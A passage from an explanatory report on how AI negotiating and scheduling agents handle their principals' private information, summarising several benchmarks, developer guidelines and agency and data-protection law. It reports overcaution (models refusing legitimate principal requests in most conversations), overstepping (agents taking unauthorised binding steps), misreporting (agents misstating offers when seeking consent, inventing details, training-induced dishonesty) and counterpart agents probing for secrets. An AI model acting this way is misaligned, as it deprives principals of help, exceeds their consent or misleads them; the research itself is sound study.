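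A program with access to every calendar finds the lowest-cost schedule. *Excess cost* is the cost an agent's user bears beyond their share of that schedule's cost. Zou and colleagues also ran four fixed protocols in which agents exchange coded messages instead of ordinary language. The table shows the results when all errands cost the same.

| Protocol | What the agents send | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | VPS |
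|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-welfare | Scores for up to 12 proposed slots at a time | 100% | 0.27 | 25.05 |
| IMAP | The cost of every slot, sent to one organiser | 100% | 0.26 | 12.40 |
| SD-MAP | Yes or no to one slot at a time | 62.2% | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| DSM-private | Scores for at most two proposed slots at a time | 45.8% | 0.98 | 0.00 |

DSM-welfare leaked twice as much as IMAP without scheduling more meetings or finding better slots, so at least half of its leakage was unnecessary. DSM-private scheduled fewer than half as many meetings as IMAP, but some of its failures came from settings that make it stop searching early, not from privacy.

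IMAP also reveals more than a booking requires. One list covering 16 slots shifts 16 beliefs by 0.5 each, for a total of 8. An agent attends three meetings per game on average, and in each one two colleagues learn that it could make the chosen slot, so the bookings themselves shift beliefs by a total of only 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 over the whole game.

DSM-private reveals some information despite its score of zero, because an agent that proposes a slot suggests that its user is free then. In a separate check, Zou and colleagues found that the protocol leaked about 864 slots' worth of information over 90 games, or 1.9 per agent in each game. They allow five slots for necessary communication, so the score is probably zero because the leakage stayed within that allowance. A trusted program that read every calendar and announced only the chosen slots would probably also score zero, and it would schedule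 every meeting, because the tasks are all solvable. Agents that can use such a program or its cryptographic equivalent therefore don't have to choose between scheduling every meeting and a VPS of zero.

### When silence shifts the cost

The table shows the seven language models' results with ordinary messages when the costs of moving errands varied. *Unevenness* is how far an agent's excess cost was from the average for its game, so lower is better.

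| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Unevenness | VPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

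These VPS scores can't be compared with those of the fixed protocols, because they are based on the agents' own reports of their beliefs instead of the set meanings of coded messages. Llama's score of 3.5 therefore doesn't show that it revealed less than IMAP.

Models that leaked more tended to schedule more meetings. DeepSeek's scheduling rate was 7 percentage points higher than Llama's, but it leaked over four times as much. The additional meetings explain only about 0.2 of the 12-slot difference in leakage. The rest may have helped the agents coordinate, but much of it was probably unnecessary. When all errands cost the same, Qwen scheduled 93% of meetings and had a VPS of 10.5, while DeepSeek scheduled 90% and had a VPS of 19.2.

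GPT-5.4 Mini shows what can happen when an agent withholds useful information. It proposed slots about as often as the other models and mentioned its availability at least as often, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the others. Its colleagues then had little reason to choose a slot that was easier for its user. It had the highest excess cost and the worst unevenness, although its unevenness was unremarkable when all errands cost the same. The instructions forbade agents to share their cost functions but let them say that a move would be difficult, so it could have revealed more without breaking the rules. Alice would likewise end up paying for storage if her agent never mentioned that the moving date mattered to her.

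The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers counted mentions of costs with a keyword search, which found only 63% of the mentions in a small hand-checked sample. Llama also had both the lowest VPS and the lowest unevenness, which shows that low leakage and fair sharing can go together. However, VPS in this benchmark tracks only whether others know that a slot is taken, not what it would cost to move the errand there. An agent can therefore say a lot about its costs and still have a low VPS. In a separate set of games with teams of identical models, Llama's agents used the word "errand" in 1,548 messages, while GPT-5.4 Mini's never did.

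Agents also leaked more when they spoke first. Those that spoke first about a meeting had an average VPS of 4.71 for that meeting, compared with 3.78 for those that spoke later. Excess costs did not differ significantly between the two, so the extra disclosure had no measurable benefit for users.

The calendars also described the errands, and some descriptions were sensitive, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. Zou and colleagues observed no leaks of these details in the main runs. In the games between identical models, some of which included an agent that probed for information, a keyword search found such details in 35 of 36,858 messages. The agents did not need to reveal these details to schedule a meeting, and they almost always kept them private.

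### Failures that privacy rules do not require

Agents can also fail because they handle privacy rules badly. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 100 scenarios where agents from two organisations have to produce something together, such as a schedule or a table. Each agent has private records and explicit rules about what it must not reveal. For example, a logistics company's agent is allowed to say that Thursday is impossible, but not that the company is meeting a particular customer that day.

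The table groups the results by the model that started the conversation and averages them over four partners. A task counts as completed only if the agents met every requirement.

| Starting model | Completed, no privacy rules | Completed, with rules | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
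| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% |

Park and colleagues conclude that privacy rules substantially impair collaboration. With the rules, the share of individual requirements that the agents met fell by 3 to 8 percentage points for all four starting models, but the share of whole tasks they completed fell for only two models and rose for the other two. The paper describes the runs without rules as collaborations in some places and as the starting agent's standalone performance in others. If the starting agent worked alone in those runs, having a strong partner in the other runs could explain some of the increases. In the runs with rules, Llama completed 55% of tasks when its partner was GPT-5.1 and 19% when its partner was another Llama.

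The researchers used a model to filter out scenarios whose rules made the goal impossible, so the rules should not have prevented success. Many failures came from how the agents applied them. In about 35% of the cases Park and colleagues sampled, an agent was too vague to be useful. One agent had to hide only the port number in a database address but hid most of the address. In 41% of the failed tasks they sampled, an agent made up a detail instead of saying that it could not share the real one. One gave the wrong street for a bus route when it was supposed to give a more general location.

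An invented moving date would leave the landlord's agent worse off than no date at all. Alice's agent could say "She would rather not discuss why, but she needs to move at the start of next month", which is true and gives the landlord's agent what it needs.

Agents were better at leaving out part of their data than at altering a sensitive value so that they could still use it. GPT-5.1's average privacy score was 0.65 under rules that required leaving data out and 0.35 under rules that required altering it. "Never mention the flatmate" is therefore probably easier for Alice's agent to follow than "Give the date her lease ends only in general terms". About 75% of the worst violations came in an agent's first three turns. Asking the agents to reason step by step about the rules barely changed the results.

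### Good deals with less disclosure

Some deals improve when the agents know less about each other. In bargaining experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, agents knew either both exact reservation prices or only whether a mutually acceptable price existed. The score was 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. With up to six messages, knowing the exact prices lowered Grok 4.7's average score from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57, but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83.

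Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and 64.1% when they knew the exact amounts. With exact amounts, agents demanded better prices, and some buyers offered less than the sellers asked even though a trade would have benefited both. They suggest giving agents enough information to find useful actions, and adding more detail only if it improves the outcome.

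The timing of a disclosure can also make it safer. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes an experiment in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. For some of the pairs that reached a deal, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people whose first deal was final. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which the pairs had almost never included themselves.

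Yang and Nyarko explain that a buyer with an urgent deadline has reason to hide it while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is settled, the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise it. They cite an auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, while 94% of winners did so afterwards.

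Suppose Alice and the landlord have agreed on $2,700 and the later moving date. A mediator that knew how much the date mattered to each side could propose the earlier date for $2,750. If she accepted, the landlord would learn that the earlier date was worth at least $50 a month to her, but not that her lease was ending. This only partly protects her, because the landlord could remember this at renewal. The participants in the experiment knew they were not competing for their bonuses, which may have made them more open than a landlord and a tenant would be.

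### Measuring the avoidable part

Alice can get a lease while revealing very little of what she wants to keep private. The landlord has to learn that her limit is at least the rent, that she needs two bedrooms and when she wants to move in. The landlord does not need to know her exact limit, the date her current lease ends, or anything about the pregnancy or the flatmate.

A benchmark could measure how much agents leak beyond this minimum. The five-slot allowance in CalBench is a first attempt, but it stays the same whatever the agents book. The program that finds the lowest-cost schedule could supply a better baseline. Researchers would announce only the slots it chose and calculate how much this changed each observer's beliefs. If agents booked the same meetings at the same cost, any further change in those beliefs would be avoidable leakage. The calculation should also cover beliefs about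 costs, to show how much an agent must reveal about them to get its user a fair share.

For rents, a trusted program would read Alice's limit and the landlord's floor, then announce a rent or report that no deal was possible. A guessing program would try to find her limit, once from that announcement and once from a full negotiation between agents, and researchers would compare its accuracy. They would have to repeat the comparison with several pricing rules, because under halfway pricing even a careless agent would appear to leak nothing beyond the outcome. Rules that reveal less, such as a yes or no to an index rent, can miss worthwhile deals, so the researchers should report both the leakage and the number of missed deals.

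## Whether confidentiality is a limit, a cost or the principal's decision

A leak that gains Alice nothing is a mistake, but what her agent should do is less clear when a disclosure would help her. The landlord might take $50 off the rent on learning that Alice is pregnant, or prefer her to another applicant on learning that she could pay $3,000.

Alice's agent could follow one of three rules. With a *fixed line*, it never reveals certain facts, whatever it could get in return. With *weighing*, it reveals a fact when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm from lost privacy. With *asking*, it leaves the decision to her.

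### The case for each rule

An agent that treats confidentiality as a fixed limit is hard to talk into disclosure. A landlord's agent can make disclosure look more worthwhile by inventing an insurance requirement, but the limit applies regardless of what disclosure is worth. Fixed rules can also make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", according to Anthropic's explanation of its approach to Claude. Anthropic reserves them for a few high-stakes behaviours because a rigid rule can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

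A fixed limit on disclosure also keeps a refusal from revealing the answer. Suppose 5% of applicants are pregnant, and the landlord's agent asks whether health has anything to do with the request for a second bedroom. If every applicant's agent declines to answer, the landlord learns nothing from the refusal. But if agents always decline for pregnant applicants and answer "no" for 80% of the others, 21% of the applicants whose agents decline are pregnant. Agents that decide case by case will tend to produce this pattern, because they have no reason to withhold a favorable answer.

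The case for weighing the harm of a disclosure against its benefit is that every useful conversation reveals something. An agent that withheld everything a landlord could exploit could not say how many bedrooms Alice needs or when she wants to move. Weighing also lets the agent decide whether to disclose facts that Alice never thought to list.

Asking Alice helps because she knows things her agent doesn't, such as whether she has told her parents about the baby, and because she will live with the consequences. Her agent can tell her what the landlord is offering, and she can judge whether it is worth the disclosure.

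### Weighing a year's rent

Suppose Alice's agent has a 90% chance of getting the flat for $2,700 a month if it keeps her limit secret. If it reveals the limit, it is certain to get the flat, but for $2,900 a month.

| | Chance of a deal | Gain over a year if there is a deal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit secret | 90% | $3,600 | $3,240 |
| Reveal it | 100% | $1,200 | $1,200 |

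Keeping her limit secret is worth $2,040 more to Alice than disclosing it, and secrecy would remain the better choice unless the estimates were badly wrong. Disclosure would be better only if secrecy reduced the chance of a deal to below one third, or if Alice could reveal her limit and still pay less than $2,730.

The rule also works well for "needs two bedrooms". Suppose leaving this out would halve her chance of a suitable flat, costing her $1,620 on average. Mentioning it might lead the landlord to guess that she is pregnant. Even if mentioning it carried a 5% chance of a $10,000 loss, the expected loss would be $500, so her agent should mention the bedrooms.

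The pregnancy itself is much harder to price. If disclosing it saves Alice $600 and carries a 5% chance that her employer finds out, as assumed earlier, disclosure is worthwhile only if the employer's finding out would cost her less than $12,000. She may have no idea whether it would. Some of the harm has no price, such as losing the chance to be the first to tell her parents. Developers who grade agents on the rents they get will probably end up with agents that underestimate such harms.

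The flatmate's credit record shows a different fault. An agent that weighs only Alice's interests would reveal the record, and it might still do so if it gave the flatmate's interests equal weight. Suppose that mentioning the record would save Alice $20 a month, or $240 a year. If there is a 5% chance that the agency later turns the flatmate down, costing the flatmate $3,000, the expected harm is $150, so the agent would still disclose the record. Alice would gain at the expense of the flatmate, who never agreed to the exchange.

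Even when every consequence can be priced, repeated dealings can change whether disclosure is worthwhile. Suppose a gentler landlord would settle at $2,720 a month for certain after learning Alice's limit. Disclosure then saves her $120 in the first year compared with secrecy. But if there is a 5% chance that the landlord uses her limit at renewal to charge $2,950 instead of $2,700, the expected cost in the second year is $150, more than the saving. Her agent would have to predict how long she will stay and what the landlord will remember.

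### Legal duties

Human agents already work under a duty of confidentiality. Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, bars an agent from using or communicating the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party.

This duty allows some disclosures. A human agent may tell the landlord that Alice needs two bedrooms, because that serves her purposes and is part of the job she gave the agent. Revealing her limit to please the landlord, or to close the deal quickly and collect a commission, would breach the duty. The law always forbids disloyal disclosures, and whether it allows others depends on what the principal has authorised.

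Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that developers should train AI agents to be similarly loyal to their principals, except where that would break the law. It also warns that a company could give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. If a letting platform supplied Alice's agent and secretly told it to close deals quickly, the agent might mention the end of her lease because that helps the platform.

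Companies that handle personal data in Europe have a separate duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. A fact isn't necessary just because it might be useful, but much depends on how the company describes the purpose. A company doesn't need to know about the pregnancy to arrange a tenancy, but it could justify collecting almost anything if it described the purpose as "getting Alice the best possible terms".

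Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data, and explicit consent is one way to meet them. The regulation exempts what people do for purely personal reasons, but not the companies that provide the means of processing personal data. It protects the flatmate as much as Alice, and Alice cannot consent on the flatmate's behalf.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, combines all three rules. Models should lean towards keeping a user's private content confidential unless something marks it as shareable. This includes paraphrases that reveal enough to reconstruct it, so a remark that $2,900 "would be a stretch" could count as a disclosure. Before giving private information to an outsider on a user's behalf, a model should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the disclosure is reasonable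 and within the user's request. If it is unsure how sensitive the information is, it should ask for permission or avoid the interaction.

These rules come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on confidentiality or lying.

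OpenAI also ranks instructions, so that those from the developer, the company that builds a product on the model, generally override the user's. That ranking makes sense for a shop's customer service agent, which represents the shop, but when an agent represents Alice, it leaves room for the conflict of interest that Riedl and Desai describe.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also distinguishes the people Claude works for from everyone else it deals with. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude can therefore keep Alice's limit from the landlord, but it cannot lie about it.

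### Withholding and lying

The landlord's agent asks for the most that Alice could pay. Her agent could reply in four ways.

| Reply | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| "Her limit is $3,000." | Discloses |
| "I can't discuss that. We are offering $2,750." | Withholds |
| "She has never paid more than $2,300 in rent." (true) | Misleads |
| "She can't go above $2,800." | Lies |

Withholding information leaves the landlord as uncertain as before, while misleading and lying are meant to create a false belief. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rank the four kinds of reply in the same order on their honesty scale.

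By default, OpenAI wants its models not to mislead anyone, including third parties, but a user can override this with an explicit instruction. Alice could therefore tell her agent to bluff, but the agent should not decide to do so on its own. Other rules, such as the one against helping with illicit behaviour, would still apply. Anthropic is stricter and wants Claude basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone. One of its reasons, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that as AI systems become more influential, people will need to be able to trust them.

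A clumsy refusal can reveal what it is meant to protect. For example, "I can't share her medical history" suggests that there is something in it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* recommends "I can't discuss that", which doesn't name the topic, and warns that even "I can neither confirm nor deny" reveals that a secret exists. OpenAI similarly wants refusals to reveal nothing about what a model is hiding, but it allows a lie as a last resort when any refusal would give the secret away and someone with authority has explicitly marked it as confidential. Anthropic's standard on lying is stricter, and under it a better solution is to decline such questions for every client.

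Sometimes an agent can't answer truthfully without revealing a secret. If the application form asks how many people will live in the flat, "one" is accurate today but will be false within months. Alice's agent should leave that field for her, because "one" isn't a fully honest answer whether the agent treats confidentiality as a fixed limit or as a cost to weigh.

Training for tougher bargaining can weaken honesty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that training in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. When Anthropic removed that training, the next model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. This shows that developers have not yet found it easy to train for one quality without affecting the other, though it doesn't prove that a good negotiator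 has to lie.

### Secrecy without uselessness

A fixed rule against disclosure can also make an agent useless to its principal. PrincipalBench, the 75-task benchmark in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tests for this as well as for leaks. The agent gets a private briefing and usually faces another model that probes and pressures it. It can fail by stating a secret, giving in on price, hinting that its principal is eager, putting a secret in an email or listing, or revealing a third party's confidences. In another group of tasks, the principal asks for ordinary help, such as a summary of their own notes, and the agent fails only if it refuses.

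The researchers tested 13 models on 36 of the tasks, each with three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in less than 20% of cases. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. They refused wrongly in 67% of conversations and leaked in only 3%. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked them as the best agents.

The researchers also wrote seven rules for loyal agents, such as treating the other party as an adversarial stranger and never making an offer at the principal's limit. According to the abstract, the rules held Claude Sonnet to a 19.4% failure rate, but it failed 19% of the time in a single run without them. The rules made no clear difference across the nine better models and made the other three refuse even more. Agents sometimes mistook their own principal for the stranger. This happened nine times in 12 tasks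 chosen to test for it, and labeling each message with its author reduced that to three.

The researchers conclude that leaks and needless refusals trade off against each other, and that this limit is structural. Most of their evidence comes from repeatedly training small models with 8 billion parameters. When Goel and Gurevych gave current models added instructions, the models leaked less and shared more of what the recipient needed, so the trade-off is probably not universal.

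### Whether agents respect consent

Liu tests all three rules together in SovereignNegotiation-Bench. In one example, Ethan has a hospital bill of $5,450. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him before agreeing to anything above that up to $3,600, and may never agree to more. It must ask before sharing his payslips and must not mention his inheritance. The hospital's agent then asks, as if it were routine, about savings and "recent windfalls".

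The benchmark pairs each of 252 such situations, including rent renewals, with seven counterpart tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The counterpart follows fixed rules, which lets Liu measure how much a disclosure reduces the principal's gain. If the agent states its principal's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. A careful rule-based program got 70% of the gain available to its principal on average, but nothing once Liu added one sentence revealing the limit. Adding such a sentence to two language models' first messages reduced their share by about 30 percentage points in cases where they reached a deal both with and without it. This is close to a worst case, because current models are worse than this counterpart at exploiting what they know. Against such a counterpart, Alice would pay $3,000 instead of the $2,900 in the earlier calculation.

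Of the 13,755 agreements that 17 open-weight models reached, 48% broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. All but one model stated the principal's limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. They seem to have treated the limit as a restriction on the terms they could accept, but not as confidential information.

In 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model, agents took a step that needed permission without asking for it. The principal tightened the limit partway through in 30% of situations, and 13% of the agreements reached after that met the old limit but not the new one.

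Liu then tried to improve one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised steps | Negotiations with a private disclosure | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 54% | 59% |
| Checklist of legal duties | 8% | 49% | 55% |
| PrincipalBench's loyalty rules | 3% | 35% | 26% |
| Program that checks binding steps | 2% | 57% | 54% |

An ordinary program can therefore enforce consent for actions by comparing a proposed rent or document with a list of what Alice has approved. Enforcing consent for what the agent says is much harder. Liu's program didn't read the messages, and one that did would have to recognise hints as well as plain statements.

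### The costs of asking

In Liu's benchmark the principal replies at once, so asking a question uses only one of the agent's ten turns. But Alice might be in a meeting and take a few hours to reply. Suppose each such delay carries a 2% chance that another applicant takes the flat. If she expects to gain $3,240 from getting it, each question costs her about $65 on average. So her agent should ask about the pregnancy, but not about a difference of $5 a month in the rent.

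Like Meta's executives, OpenAI worries that frequent requests lead people to approve them by habit. A standing permission avoids the interruptions but can cover more than the user realises, as in the keyboard sale.

An agent may also misstate the offer when it asks for Alice's consent, in which case her consent means little. Agents in Liu's tests sometimes asked their principals to approve an amount that the counterpart had not offered. This happened in up to 7% of negotiations for 16 of the 17 models, and in 27% for the other. Some of these requests were for approval of a counteroffer, but others misstated the current offer.

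When Alice's agent asks for her approval, the request itself can give information to the landlord. If the agent answers offers up to $2,800 within seconds but takes an hour over $2,850, the landlord's agent can work out the rent above which it needs her approval. Saying "I'll check with her" also suggests that she might accept. A sample conversation in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* includes a more revealing reply: "Let me check with the seller, but I think she's pretty motivated".

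Alice's agent can avoid much of this by asking her, before the talks begin, to mark each fact a landlord is likely to ask about as shareable, secret or "ask me". During the talks, it could wait the same time before every reply, whether or not it needs to consult her. An hour's wait would hide short consultations and might do her little harm, but if she takes all afternoon to answer, the landlord will still notice the delay.

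### Matching the rule to the fact

No single rule suits all of Alice's private facts. A reasonable set of defaults would be as follows.

| Fact | Default | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Two bedrooms and a moving date | Weigh | Share them, without the reasons |
| The date matters more than a little rent | Weigh | Say so, but not how much it is worth |
| The $3,000 limit | Fixed line | Use it to judge offers, and never state it |
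| The end of the lease | Fixed line | Use it to decide when to settle, and give only the moving date |
| The pregnancy | Ask | Say nothing unless Alice has agreed |
| The flatmate's credit | Fixed line | Keep it from the agent, unless the flatmate agrees to share it |

Weighing the harm of disclosure against the gain suits facts for which a mistake would do little harm and the gain is easy to see. Asking Alice suits facts for which only she can judge the harm of disclosure, provided there are few of them. A fixed rule against disclosure suits facts that the other side will try hard to get, and facts that are not Alice's to give away.

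Advocates of strategic disclosure could object to a rule against ever revealing the principal's limit. Suppose the landlord's floor were $2,950 and the talks were about to fail. Revealing Alice's $3,000 limit might save a deal at $3,000, which would leave her no better off than walking away, or at $2,975, which would save her $300 a year compared with her limit. But her agent could usually save the $2,975 deal by offering that amount without calling it her limit. The objection is stronger when a complicated contract requires the two sides to exchange exact values.

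Advocates of data minimisation object to having the agent ask Alice, because an agent that knows about the pregnancy can leak it while waiting for her answer. However, an agent that doesn't know may not realise that it should ask. People who rely on social norms may also think that Alice's consent isn't always decisive, because a landlord has some claim to know how many people will live in the flat.

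An experiment could resolve part of this. Researchers would give several hundred participants agents that negotiate small purchases, with each agent following one of the three rules. Afterwards, participants would review everything their agent had disclosed and say which disclosures they would have refused. If the agents that weigh disclosures made few that people would have refused, asking permission would add little. In the group whose agents ask permission, researchers would also include an occasional request that no careful person would approve, and vary how many ordinary requests came before it. If participants approved the bad request far more often after 20 ordinary requests than after two, agents would have to limit their questions to facts like the pregnancy.
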